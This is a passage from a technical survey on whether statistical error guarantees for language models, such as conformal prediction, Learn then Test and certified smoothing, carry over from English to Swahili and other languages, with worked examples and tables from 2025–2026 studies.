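$$\text{error}_{\text{French}} + \text{error}_{\text{Swahili}} \;\ge\; D_{\text{out}} - \varepsilon.$$

With $D_{\text{out}} = 0.9$ and ε = 0.1, the two languages' errors add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. More data or computing power can't change this. A similar result holds for systems that translate among many languages.

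However, the theorem counts any departure from a single reference translation as an error, even a harmless rewording. It also assumes that the decoder works from the shared vectors alone, so it doesn't apply to the many translation systems whose decoders can also use the original sentence. And if the correct outputs have the same distribution for both source languages, $D_{\text{out}}$ is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any errors.

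Zhao, Hu and Risteski also prove a positive result for this last case. They assume that every sentence starts as a point in a space of meanings, drawn from the same distribution for all languages, and that each language has its own reversible function that turns a meaning into a sentence vector. Under these assumptions, a system can learn to translate between two languages without any texts translated directly between them, provided that a chain of other language pairs connects them.

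For 15 languages, 14 well-chosen pairs out of the 105 possible are enough. The error bound for an unseen pair is proportional to the sum of the errors along the chain of pairs connecting the two languages, so short chains are better. If each of the other 14 languages has a corpus paired with English, no chain has more than two links.

Real texts don't satisfy this assumption very well, because speakers of different languages write about different things and many sentences have several good translations. A translated test set such as XNLI avoids the first problem by design.

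### Label frequencies

The negative result also holds for classification, but it is usually much weaker there. Its proof works whether the outputs are sentences or labels, so the sum of a classifier's errors in two languages is at least the total variation distance between the languages' label frequencies, minus any distance that remains between their encoded texts.

Suppose that 50% of English reviews and 80% of Swahili reviews are positive. If the encoder's output contains no information about the language, a classifier that uses it will label the same share of reviews positive in both languages. A classifier that is perfect in English labels 50% of reviews positive, so it must be wrong on at least 30% of the Swahili reviews. When there are only a few possible labels, their frequencies often differ by much less than this, but two collections of translated sentences can easily have almost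 nothing in common.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues had already proved a lower limit of this kind for classification. As *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it, a classifier with no source error and a fully invariant representation has a target error above half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label frequencies, which is another measure of how much they differ. For the reviews, this limit is less than 4%, much weaker than the one from the direct argument.

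XNLI can't reveal this problem. Its translations keep their English labels, so the label frequencies are identical in all 15 languages and the lower limit is zero. An encoder that hides the language could score well on XNLI and still do badly on real Swahili text with different label frequencies.

### Do labels survive translation?

Copying a label from an English sentence to its translation is safe only if the translation preserves the meaning that matters for the task. Conneau, Lample and colleagues checked this when they built XNLI. Two bilingual annotators each relabelled 100 examples in English and 100 in French, without seeing the English originals of the French sentences. They recovered the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones.

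Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't come from translation. If the annotators' other mistakes were equally common in both languages, a drop of two points suggests that translation changed the correct label for 2% or 3% of the examples. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than 10%. French is also an easy case, and label-changing errors like the Chinese "sitting upright" may be more common in languages with fewer professional translators.

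A translation can also make an example harder without changing its label. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports that translating a premise and its hypothesis separately can reduce the number of words they share, and that inference models are very sensitive to this. For example, "weapon" might be translated as one word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Part of the measured loss in accuracy may therefore come from how the test set was made rather than from the change of language.

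If labels mostly survive, there is a simple bound that needs no labels in the target language. Suppose that the model is right about an English sentence, gives its translation the same label, and the correct label hasn't changed. Then it is also right about the translation. An error in Swahili therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail:

$$\text{error}_T \;\le\; \text{error}_S + \text{share of changed predictions} + \text{share of changed labels}.$$

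This bound uses the same reasoning as the domain-adaptation bound, but it replaces the worst disagreement between any two classifiers with one model's measured disagreement on actual translations. It depends only on the model's predictions, so whether a classifier could identify the language doesn't affect it.

For example, the larger XLM-R is wrong on 10.9% of English XNLI items. Suppose its prediction changes on 180 of 1,000 items after translation into Swahili. The 180 is invented, but the true share is at least 15.2%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 20.1% on the share of changed predictions, with 95% confidence. If translation changes 3% of the labels, the Swahili error is at most 34%, so accuracy is at least 66%. The measured accuracy is 73.9%. The bound is lower partly because it counts every changed prediction as an error, even when the model was wrong in English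 and right in Swahili.

The bound applies only to translations of text like the labelled English examples. For questions that Swahili speakers actually type, the model's error is unknown even on English translations, because the labelled examples cover different subjects and situations. Developers could translate a sample of real questions into English and pay English speakers to label them, but they would still be collecting labels for the target language, with the translator's mistakes added.

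## Do error guarantees calibrated in English hold elsewhere?

An error guarantee calibrated on English data usually fails in other languages, even when the model is only slightly less accurate in them. Labelled data in each language can restore the guarantee, but the system then passes more requests to people, and English speakers still get more automatic answers than other users.

These are statistical guarantees, so they prove nothing about any single input.

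### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the developers of the inference classifier have 19 labelled pairs that they kept out of training, and they want a coverage of 90%. They take three steps:

1. For each labelled pair, they compute a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the right label. A high score means the model did badly.
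2. They sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ pairs and a target of $1-\alpha$, the rank is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
3. For each new pair, they output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives a pair probabilities of 0.55 for neutral, 0.30 for contradiction and 0.15 for entailment, the set contains neutral and contradiction.

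The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new pair and the other 19 all come from the same source, the new pair's score for its right label is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It falls at or below the threshold if its rank is 18 or lower, which has a chance of 18/20, or 90%. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets.

The 90% is an average over all inputs and all calibration samples. Sets with only one label may be right less often, which matters if the system acts on those sets automatically.

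### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, can limit the error among the answers that a confidence gate accepts. To promise 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, the developers proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any labels, they list candidate thresholds, such as 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.50.
2. At the highest threshold, they count the labelled inputs that the gate would accept, $n$, and the correct answers among them, $c$.
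3. They compute the chance of at least $c$ correct answers if the true accuracy were exactly 95%. The threshold passes if this chance is at most 5%, which is the same as requiring a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of at least 95%.
4. They move down the list until a threshold fails, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, the gate accepts nothing.

Testing many thresholds this way doesn't increase the risk of choosing one whose true accuracy is below 95%. The procedure can choose such a threshold only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

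If all $n$ accepted answers are right, the chance in step 3 is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. A single error raises the minimum to 93. If promises in 51 languages must all hold at once with 95% confidence, one simple method is to allow each a failure chance of 5%/51, or about 0.1%. Each language then needs 136 error-free answers, nearly 7,000 in total. Only accepted answers count, so a gate that accepts 36% of Swahili requests would need about 380 labelled requests to yield 136 answers. The model's true accuracy also has to be clearly above the promised 95%. At 97%, it would get 59 answers in a row right only 17% of the time.

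In an exploratory comparison, Brom compared Learn then Test with a simpler rule that skips the test and chooses the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted sample answers are right. The comparison covered 190 evaluations, with thousands of calibration samples drawn for each. In 147 of the evaluations, the simpler rule chose too low a threshold in clearly more than 5% of the samples. Learn then Test stayed within its 5% limit in all 190.

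### Exchangeable data

Both methods assume that the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. English calibration pairs and a Swahili request aren't exchangeable. If the model is less confident in Swahili, the Swahili score will tend to rank high among the English ones, so the argument that every rank is equally likely fails. The model might still reach the promised accuracy in Swahili, but no theorem guarantees it.

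An error guarantee can fail under much smaller changes than a new language. In Brom's tests, guarantees failed on typing errors and on new requests from the same dataset in the same language. On the new requests, a fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and a 99% guarantee from Learn then Test failed for 30% of the calibration samples.

When an error guarantee fails, more of the accepted answers are wrong than the developers claimed. But a guarantee can hold while the system accepts so few answers that people have to handle most requests, and it always holds if the system accepts none.

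### An English threshold in 51 other locales

In an October 2026 preprint, Brom tested whether an error guarantee calibrated in English holds in other languages. Brom used MASSIVE, a public collection of short requests to a voice assistant, with the same requests in 52 locales. (A locale is a language as used in one place, so Chinese appears twice.) The model was Jev, a commercial system that developers can use only over the internet. For each request, Jev chose among five intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music.

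Brom chose thresholds on samples of 1,000 English requests and applied them to 1,000 different requests in each locale. Brom counted the guarantee as holding if it failed for no more than 5% of the samples, allowing for chance. Brom registered this analysis before running it but classes it as exploratory.

The 95% guarantee held in 8 of the 51 other locales. In the remaining 43, between 31% and 100% of the samples violated it. Learn then Test did no better than the shortcut because the failures came from the change of language, not from the rule for choosing a threshold.

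In English, the gate accepted more than 99% of requests, and 96.2% of the accepted answers were right, 1.2 points above the 95% target. Brom calls this margin the slack. Because the gate accepted nearly everything, any locale where Jev lost more accuracy than the slack was likely to break the guarantee. The guarantee held in every locale where Jev lost at most 1.1 points and failed in every locale where it lost 1.2 points or more.

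The losses ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points, with the largest in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. Slack alone could not offset a loss of 9.4 points, because English accuracy would have to exceed 100%. A higher threshold could help by rejecting more of the doubtful answers in those languages.

### Low calibration error and a broken promise

Jev's stated probabilities were almost as reliable in other languages as in English. Their calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 1.6% in English and ranged from 0.9% to 3.0% across all locales. A developer who checked only this figure would have expected the error guarantee to hold in other languages.

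A model can be perfectly calibrated in two languages and still make more errors in one of them. Suppose that, in both English and Swahili, a model is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 99%, and 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Its calibration error is zero in both languages. In English, its confidence is 99% for nine requests out of ten and 70% for the rest, so a gate that accepts every answer is right 96.1% of the time. In Swahili, its confidence is 99% for only three requests out of four, and the same gate is right 91.8% of the time.

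Raising the threshold above 70% would give 99% accuracy in both languages, but the gate would accept 90% of English requests and only 75% of Swahili ones. If a model's probabilities are calibrated in both languages but it is less confident in Swahili, it must therefore either make more errors in Swahili or accept fewer requests.

An error guarantee can still hold after a change of language. Brom also reports a preregistered, confirmatory experiment on streams of requests that changed partway through. Its main claim, that a particular scheme for retraining the model would beat the alternatives, failed. In one version, the requests switched from Portuguese to English. Even without any updates, the gate met its 95% guarantee in 97% of the later blocks of 500 requests, because its accuracy barely changed.

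### Calibration in each locale

Brom tested one remedy, calibrating separately in each locale, on the open model Laya but not on Jev. With an English threshold, Laya's 95% guarantee held in only one other locale, Japanese. After fine-tuning on Portuguese requests, Laya was at least 14.9 points more accurate in every locale, but the guarantee with an English threshold held in only six.

These are the results with 1,000 labelled requests in each locale:

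| Version of Laya | Rule for the threshold | Promise held, of 51 locales | Median accepted, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Sample accuracy | 3 | 257 |
| As released | Learn then Test | 35 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned | Sample accuracy | 9 | 814 |
| Fine-tuned | Learn then Test | 20 | 752 |

With the released version, Learn then Test restored the error guarantee in 35 locales, but the gate typically accepted only 45 requests in 1,000. In some of these locales, the guarantee may have held only because the gate accepted nothing, which Brom counts as meeting it. The fine-tuned version was much more useful, although its guarantee held in fewer locales.

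The failures don't contradict the theorem. Brom judged each threshold on one fixed set of 1,000 requests, which can be harder than the calibration requests by chance. When only 45 answers are accepted, one extra error lowers their accuracy by about two points. When Brom drew the calibration samples from the same requests used for judging, so that the two were exchangeable, Learn then Test's guarantee held in every locale tested.

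### One threshold of 0.9 in 51 languages

Many developers set the threshold at a round number. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold of 0.9 on three commercial interfaces in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, a preprint also from October. ("Coverage" in the title means the acceptance rate.) They sent each interface 1,000 MASSIVE requests in 51 languages, with 59 possible intents.

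OpenAI's gpt-6-luna gave the right intent a probability of 0.98 for "hey siri what's the time". It chose the same intent for the Swahili version, "hey siri saa ngapi", but with a probability of only 0.52, so the gate would pass that request to a person.

To separate such cases from plain errors, the researchers looked at requests that a model got right in both English and another language, and compared how often the gate accepted each version. They had fixed this measure, the threshold and the sample in a written plan before sending the first request of the study, so the result is confirmatory. All figures are in per cent or percentage points:

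| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests accepted | 59 | 75 | 78 |
| Swahili requests accepted | 36 | 41 | 48 |
| Accepted English answers that were wrong | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Accepted Swahili answers that were wrong | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| English lead when both answers were right, mean of 50 languages | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| The same lead over Swahili | 25 | 30 | 22 |

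English had the highest acceptance rate on all three interfaces. In every language, at most 8.2% of accepted answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.9 therefore mostly avoids the high error rates that a lower one might allow, but users of other languages have to wait for a person more often than English users. On gpt-6-luna, the gate held back a correct answer to 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% of English ones.

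Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference. In a secondary analysis from the same plan, the researchers recalculated each language's acceptance rate as if 75% of its answers were correct. The rate for English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than the average language's. Calibration error was again a poor indicator of lower acceptance rates. On gpt-6-luna, every language's calibration error was within 1.8 points of the English figure, but acceptance rates were up to 32 points lower.

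An XLM-R classifier fine-tuned on labelled requests in all the languages had a much smaller English lead of 1.8 points. It accepted 91% of English requests, but in Khmer, where it did worst, 13.9% of its accepted answers were wrong.

On natural language inference, the same threshold led to many more errors. In an exploratory test on 300 XNLI pairs per language, gpt-6-luna's gate accepted 68% of the English pairs and got 11% of them wrong. In Swahili it accepted 56% and got 28% wrong. Only three of the 15 languages had any threshold that met a 5% error target on the tuning pairs, and all three missed the target on new pairs. Some of these errors may come from XNLI's labels, which annotators didn't always reproduce even in English.

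### Thresholds for each language

Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't close the gap. In further exploratory analyses, Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error target on 500 labelled MASSIVE requests and tested it on the other 500. They also used Learn then Test to certify thresholds with 90% confidence. The certified acceptance rates below count a failed certification as accepting nothing:

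| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold, English accepted | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Fitted threshold, mean of other languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Certification succeeded, 150 labels | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| Certification succeeded, 300 labels | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| Certification succeeded, 500 labels | 18% | 87% | 78% |
| Certified threshold, English accepted, 500 labels | 24% | 74% | 78% |
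| Certified threshold, mean of other languages, 500 labels | 6% | 45% | 46% |

Each success rate is a share of all pairings of a language with a random sample of labels. Although the fitted thresholds look better, about half exceeded 5% error on new requests, much as the shortcut did in Brom's evaluations. Certification avoids this but accepts fewer requests. With 500 labels, Perplexity's model could be certified for every sample in English but for only 12% of samples in Khmer.

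Each certificate also covers just one language. If developers certified all 51 languages at 90% confidence, about five certificates could fail on average without contradicting the theory. The researchers didn't test a guarantee that holds in every language at once, which would need more labels.

The list of candidate thresholds can determine whether Learn then Test certifies anything. The procedure starts at the highest threshold and stops at the first failure, so it certifies nothing if too few answers reach that first threshold. When Yao and colleagues added 1.00 to the top of their list, they could no longer certify any threshold for the Microsoft and Perplexity models, whose probabilities never reach 1.00. Brom's version skips thresholds with too few accepted answers to pass.

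### Translating requests into English

Translating requests into English before classification nearly closed the gap between English and other languages at the 0.9 threshold. In an exploratory test, Yao and colleagues translated all 50,000 non-English requests with a small language model, gpt-5.4-mini. The average English lead fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. The acceptance rate for Swahili rose from 36% to 58% on gpt-6-luna, from 41% to 72% on Microsoft's model and from 48% to 76% on Perplexity's.

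MASSIVE's non-English versions were translated from English, so translating them back might recover the original sentences and overstate the improvement. About 18% of the back-translations matched the original English, ignoring case and punctuation. But the improvement was nearly as large without them, and it also held for the half of the back-translations least similar to the originals.

Translation helped less when each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate. English's lead fell from 18.0 to 6.7 points on Microsoft's model and from 18.9 to 10.8 on Perplexity's. On gpt-6-luna, the lead fell from 17.3 to 13.7, and the gain for other languages was too small to distinguish from chance.

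Translating Swahili requests into English doesn't make an English guarantee valid for them either. A translated request can contain mistakes that no English speaker would make, so it isn't exchangeable with the English calibration data. The error rate among accepted Swahili answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's model, although it fell slightly on Microsoft's. Developers who want a guarantee would still have to label some Swahili requests and calibrate on their translations.

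Translating the developer's instructions into the user's language does not reliably reduce the English lead, which changed by less than three points on two interfaces and grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna.

### Requests written in African languages

English also had the advantage when the English version was the translation. In another exploratory test, Yao and colleagues used requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. Of these requests, 622 came with a human translation into English. Among requests that a model got right in both versions, the gate accepted the English version more often, by 28.5 points on gpt-6-luna, 33.4 on Microsoft's model and 25.0 on Perplexity's.

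This makes it unlikely that awkward translations cause the whole gap in MASSIVE. Accuracy was also much lower on the originals. Microsoft's model was right on 53% of them, compared with 88% of the English versions. Translation would therefore improve both the answers and the acceptance rate.

With machine translation, which a real system would have to use, the average English lead over five of the languages was 13.3 to 32.1 points. The smallest gap was 5.7 points, for Swahili on gpt-6-luna. The lead over Swahili on MASSIVE was 25 points, so translated test sets may exaggerate the disadvantage of Swahili speakers on that interface. But the two datasets contain different requests and intents, which may explain part of the difference.

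### Large sets in Swahili and Arabic

Conformal prediction can reach its target in every language and still leave most decisions to people. Yao and colleagues built prediction sets from gpt-6-luna's answers to 150 requests per language, aiming for 90% coverage. They compared one threshold for all languages with a separate threshold for each:

| Language | Right label in set, one threshold | Sets with one label, one threshold | Right label in set, separate thresholds | Sets with one label, separate thresholds |
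|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 53% | 91% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 27% | 95% | 7% |
| Khmer | 84% | 30% | 94% | 8% |

With one threshold, coverage averaged 91% but fell below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. Separate thresholds brought every language above 90%, but only 7% of Swahili sets then contained a single intent that the system could act on. Part of this drop comes from gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimal places. In most languages, the threshold included every intent with a probability of at least 0.01, so a set had only one intent if the probabilities of the other 58 all rounded to zero. The drop was smaller with a different score that was less affected by rounding.

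Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, a November preprint, found a similar pattern on medical exam questions. The study calibrated two open models separately on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. Coverage came within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 settings tested. These are the results for a target of 90%, after adjusting the models' probabilities to make them less overconfident. The last column ranks the answers by confidence and needs no sets:

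| Model and language | Accuracy | Share of options in the average set | Sets with every option | Error on the most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56.1% | 63% | 25% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43.0% | 78% | 40% | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 86% | 55% | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 89% | 67% | 54.3% |

Qwen's sets were clearly larger in Arabic than in English. For Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, the difference was too small to be sure of. Its sets were of little use in either language, because including each option at random with 90% probability would also give 90% coverage.

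Here too, a low calibration error did not mean that a gate would be useful. After the adjustment, Qwen's calibration error was 3.5% in Arabic and 6.8% in English, but more than a third of the most confident fifth of its Arabic answers were wrong. A gate with guaranteed 95% accuracy would therefore have to accept very few Arabic answers, if any.

The results don't show that Arabic itself causes the larger sets, because the English and Arabic questions come from different exams, with different subjects and numbers of options. Mariya gives the same caution and reports no preregistered analysis.

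### Unknown mixtures of languages

The mixture of languages a system faces may also change over time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on images and English text, adapts conformal prediction to new mixtures of known groups. Applying the method to languages is an extension that the preprint doesn't test.

Suppose there are $K$ languages with $n_k$ labelled calibration inputs each, and let $m_k(q)$ be the number of scores in language $k$ that are at most $q$. A separate classifier estimates the probability $\lambda_k$ that a new input belongs to each language. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

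$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration inputs in each of English and Swahili, and an even mix of the two languages, a threshold that covers 97 of the English scores and 83 of the Swahili scores meets a 90% coverage target for users as a whole, but Swahili speakers get only 83% coverage.

A program can identify the language of most text almost perfectly, so all the weight goes to one language and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction with that language's own labels. Estimated weights would matter more for very short inputs, such as a place name, that could belong to several languages. Developers could also use the threshold of the hardest language for everyone. The error guarantee would then hold for any mixture of the calibrated languages, but English speakers would get larger prediction sets than they need.

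None of these options covers a language without calibration labels, because such a language has no term in the sum. Wang and colleagues also propose a version that needs no group labels and gives more weight to calibration inputs whose embeddings resemble the new one. This version could use similar English requests to calibrate a Swahili one. They support it with experiments but no proof, and it would fail if the model made more mistakes on Swahili requests than on the English ones closest to them. As with the bounds on accuracy in an unlabelled language, a guarantee would need an assumption that could be checked only with Swahili labels.

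## What can be guaranteed for generative models?

Developers can give a statistical guarantee of how often a generative model answers acceptably when prompts are drawn at random from a written specification, which can include several languages. Pointwise certificates for generative models also exist, but they cover small changes to an image or a few replaced words in English. None appears to cover a change of language.

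### Judging whether two answers match

A program can easily check whether two labels are the same, but a generative model can word the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or, in Swahili, "Mji mkuu wa Australia ni Canberra". The methods below therefore mostly rely on a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether two answers mean the same thing or whether an answer is acceptable.

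The judge can make mistakes, possibly more in some languages than in others. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, used a language model to grade answers in 17 languages. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found them all correct. The Clopper–Pearson method then puts the judge's overall error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. But if they spread the sample evenly, each language had only about six verdicts, and six correct out of six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% at the same confidence level.

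### Smoothing with a judge

Seferis and colleagues use a judge to turn generation into classification, so that randomized smoothing applies. If every distinct text counted as its own label, the votes would be spread over too many labels for any to win a majority. The judge therefore sorts the answers into groups. It can label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's fixed commands, or compare it with the answers so far, starting a new group if it finds none with the same meaning. The largest group wins, and its share of the votes determines the radius.

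With fixed labels, the model and the judge together form an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem therefore applies to the judge's verdict however inaccurate the judge is. A claim about what the answers really mean needs an assumption about the judge's errors. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and the judge mistakes each for the other at the same rate ε. If a share $p$ of the answers truly belongs to the majority kind, the judge counts a share $q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$, so

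$$p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If $q$ is at least 0.9 and ε is 0.05, then $p$ is at least 0.944. The correction raises the share because random mistakes pull the votes towards an even split. If the developers know only an upper limit on ε, using that limit in the formula can overstate $p$. A second theorem in the paper is safer in this case because it shows that if $q$ is above ½, then $q$ itself is a valid lower bound on $p$ for any ε below ½.

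Both theorems assume that the judge errs equally often in each direction. A judge that is too lenient in Swahili breaks this assumption. Suppose 40% of the answers are acceptable, and the judge approves all of these but also 30% of the unacceptable ones. It errs on only 18% of the answers, but it approves 58% of them, so the system certifies "acceptable" although most of the answers aren't.

Seferis and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They added noise to the image, left the question unchanged, and had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 noisy copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, but the average radius with 100 copies was only about 60% as large. The radius covers only changes to the image, so translating the question into Swahili would require a new certificate. The researchers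 leave noise on words to future work because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise.

### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to the words of a prompt. Their certified radius is the number of words that an attacker can replace without changing the answer. The method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the system keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
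2. The system makes 1,000 copies of this shortened text. In each, it keeps a random selection of the words and replaces the rest with synonyms, mostly from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.
3. It turns the copies into vectors, groups similar ones together and discards all but the largest group. This "denoising" is meant to remove copies whose meaning has drifted.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each remaining copy, and the lead of the most common answer determines the radius.

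They tested it on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The last task requires generation, but the final number serves as the label, so it doesn't need a judge. These are the average certified radii, in words:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK (hides random words) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills the gaps) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
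| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering accounts for less than a third of the improvement over RanMASK on each task.

These radii are better treated as estimates than as proven limits. The theorem behind them bounds the change an attack can make to an answer's vote share by γΔ. Here Δ is the probability that a copy keeps at least one of the changed words, and γ is the highest probability that such a copy votes differently. Setting γ to 1 would require no assumption about the model. Wang and colleagues instead set it to the leading answer's vote share, assuming that the vote doesn't depend on whether a copy keeps the changed words.

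An attacker would look for a word that violates this assumption. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps five, and the attacker changes one, so Δ is 0.25. There are two labels, and the leading one wins every copy that keeps this word and 60% of the others, or 70% overall. The approximation gives this label at least 70% − 0.7 × 25% = 52.5% of the vote after the change, which certifies the prediction. But if the change flips every copy that keeps the word, the label gets only 45% and loses.

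The proof has two other weak points. It assumes that a word has no influence on the copies that replace it, but the choice of synonym depends on the original word. It also bounds changes in the vote over all copies, while the method counts only the copies kept after clustering.

The datasets, the prompts and WordNet are all in English, and a radius of three or four words would be too small to cover most translations anyway.

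### Sampling prompts from a specification

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of failure instead of trying to rule it out, because a model will inevitably fail on some prompts. Lumos is a programming language for writing specifications, which are programs that draw random prompts and check the model's answers.

For example, a specification for three-turn conversations stores a set of questions with links between related ones. The program draws a first question, a second linked to the first, and a third linked to the second. It sends each to the model along with the conversation so far, and a judge decides whether all three answers are acceptable. After many conversations, the Clopper–Pearson method bounds the probability that all three answers are acceptable. In another specification, the image model Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least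 90% of the time for right turns in the rain.

To keep the draws independent, the judge must start a new session for each one, and no tool may reuse stored responses. If a provider updated a commercial model during the test, the result would not be valid for either version.

### 200 questions in ten languages

The specification can also include a random choice of language for each question. Suppose a program draws 200 factual questions and picks one of ten languages for each with equal probability. A judge finds that 190 of the answers mean the same as the model's English answer to the same question. Using the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the judge would approve at least 91.7% of answers to questions drawn this way.

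If 3% of all answers were inconsistent ones that the judge wrongly approved, the true consistency rate could be as low as 88.7%.

The claim is also an average over the ten languages. If the other nine were perfect, a rate of 91.7% would still allow one language to be consistent only 17% of the time. A separate bound for each language avoids this problem but is much weaker. If 19 of 20 answers were consistent in each language, each bound would be 78.4%, or about 68% if all ten must hold at once with 95% confidence.

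The bound doesn't cover a language that the specification leaves out. If Yoruba isn't among the ten, the program never draws a Yoruba question, so the results would be the same whether the model answered all Yoruba questions correctly or none. Adding more questions in the ten included languages wouldn't extend the bound to Yoruba.

Developers therefore have to decide which languages to include, and a model's own list of supported languages is a poor guide. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, prompted five models to list the languages they support, phrasing the request in 20 ways. The lists from Llama 4 Maverick ranged from one language to 183. The combined lists from GPT-5.4 and from Claude Opus 4.6 each contained 187 languages. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the results with a language-identification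 program. For Llama 4 Maverick, 134 languages passed at least once, but only English passed for all 20 phrasings.

Developers also can't rely on a model to refuse tasks in languages it handles poorly. In tests of storytelling, conversation, translation and programming across 203 languages, the models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks but got far fewer right.

### Bounds for one prompt

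A specification varies the prompt, but a model can also give different answers to the same prompt because it usually samples each token at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A judge again decides what counts as harmful.

If 1,000 answers to the prompt include no harmful ones, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the risk of a harmful answer is about 0.53% at the 99% confidence level Nazeri and colleagues use. The lower limit is zero, which doesn't show whether there is any risk, so they calculate a different lower limit. The model supplies the probability of each token in an answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found so far therefore gives a total that can't exceed the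 true risk. This limit holds with certainty, but it only gives a minimum for the risk.

A Swahili translation is a different prompt with its own probabilities, so a bound for the English version doesn't apply to it. Developers would need to test each translation separately, which is practical for a few critical questions. A specification can cover millions of prompts, but its bound holds only on average across them.

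### How often answers disagree

In practice, agreement between languages can be far below the 95% in the example above. Diskind and colleagues asked factual questions about some 2,000 people, places and other subjects in 13 languages. When the model answered directly in the language of the question, only 49.8% of pairs of answers in different languages agreed. The paper tests models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

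Much of the disagreement comes from wrong answers, since only about 55% of the direct answers were right. Accuracy and consistency are hard to separate because two right answers to the same question always agree, so a more accurate model will usually be more consistent too.

The researchers separated consistency from accuracy when they tested a way to improve the answers. They had the model work through each question in several languages and combined the results, which raised agreement to 74.1%. To see how much of this came from better accuracy, they took the original agreement rates for pairs with two, one or no right answers and applied them to the new mix of pairs. This gave an expected agreement of 68.1%, so the other six points were a gain in consistency that accuracy didn't explain. The method needs no extra training, but it uses more computation for every question and provides no guarantee.

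### Training for consistency

Another option is to train the model to give consistent answers across languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines consistency by comparing two ways to get an English answer to an English question. One is to ask the model directly. The other is to translate the question into, say, Swahili, have the model answer in Swahili, and translate the answer back. The model is consistent if both ways give nearly the same probability for every possible answer. The definition allows one set of probabilities to be sharpened or flattened first, by raising them all to the same power and rescaling them to add up to 1.

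Their training objective rewards agreement with the original model's round-trip answers and penalises drift from its direct answers. The weight $\beta_1$ sets the strength of the reward for English questions, and $\beta_2$ does the same for Swahili. At the optimum, the probability of an English answer $y$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{direct}}(y)\; p_{\text{round trip}}(y)^{\beta_1}.$$

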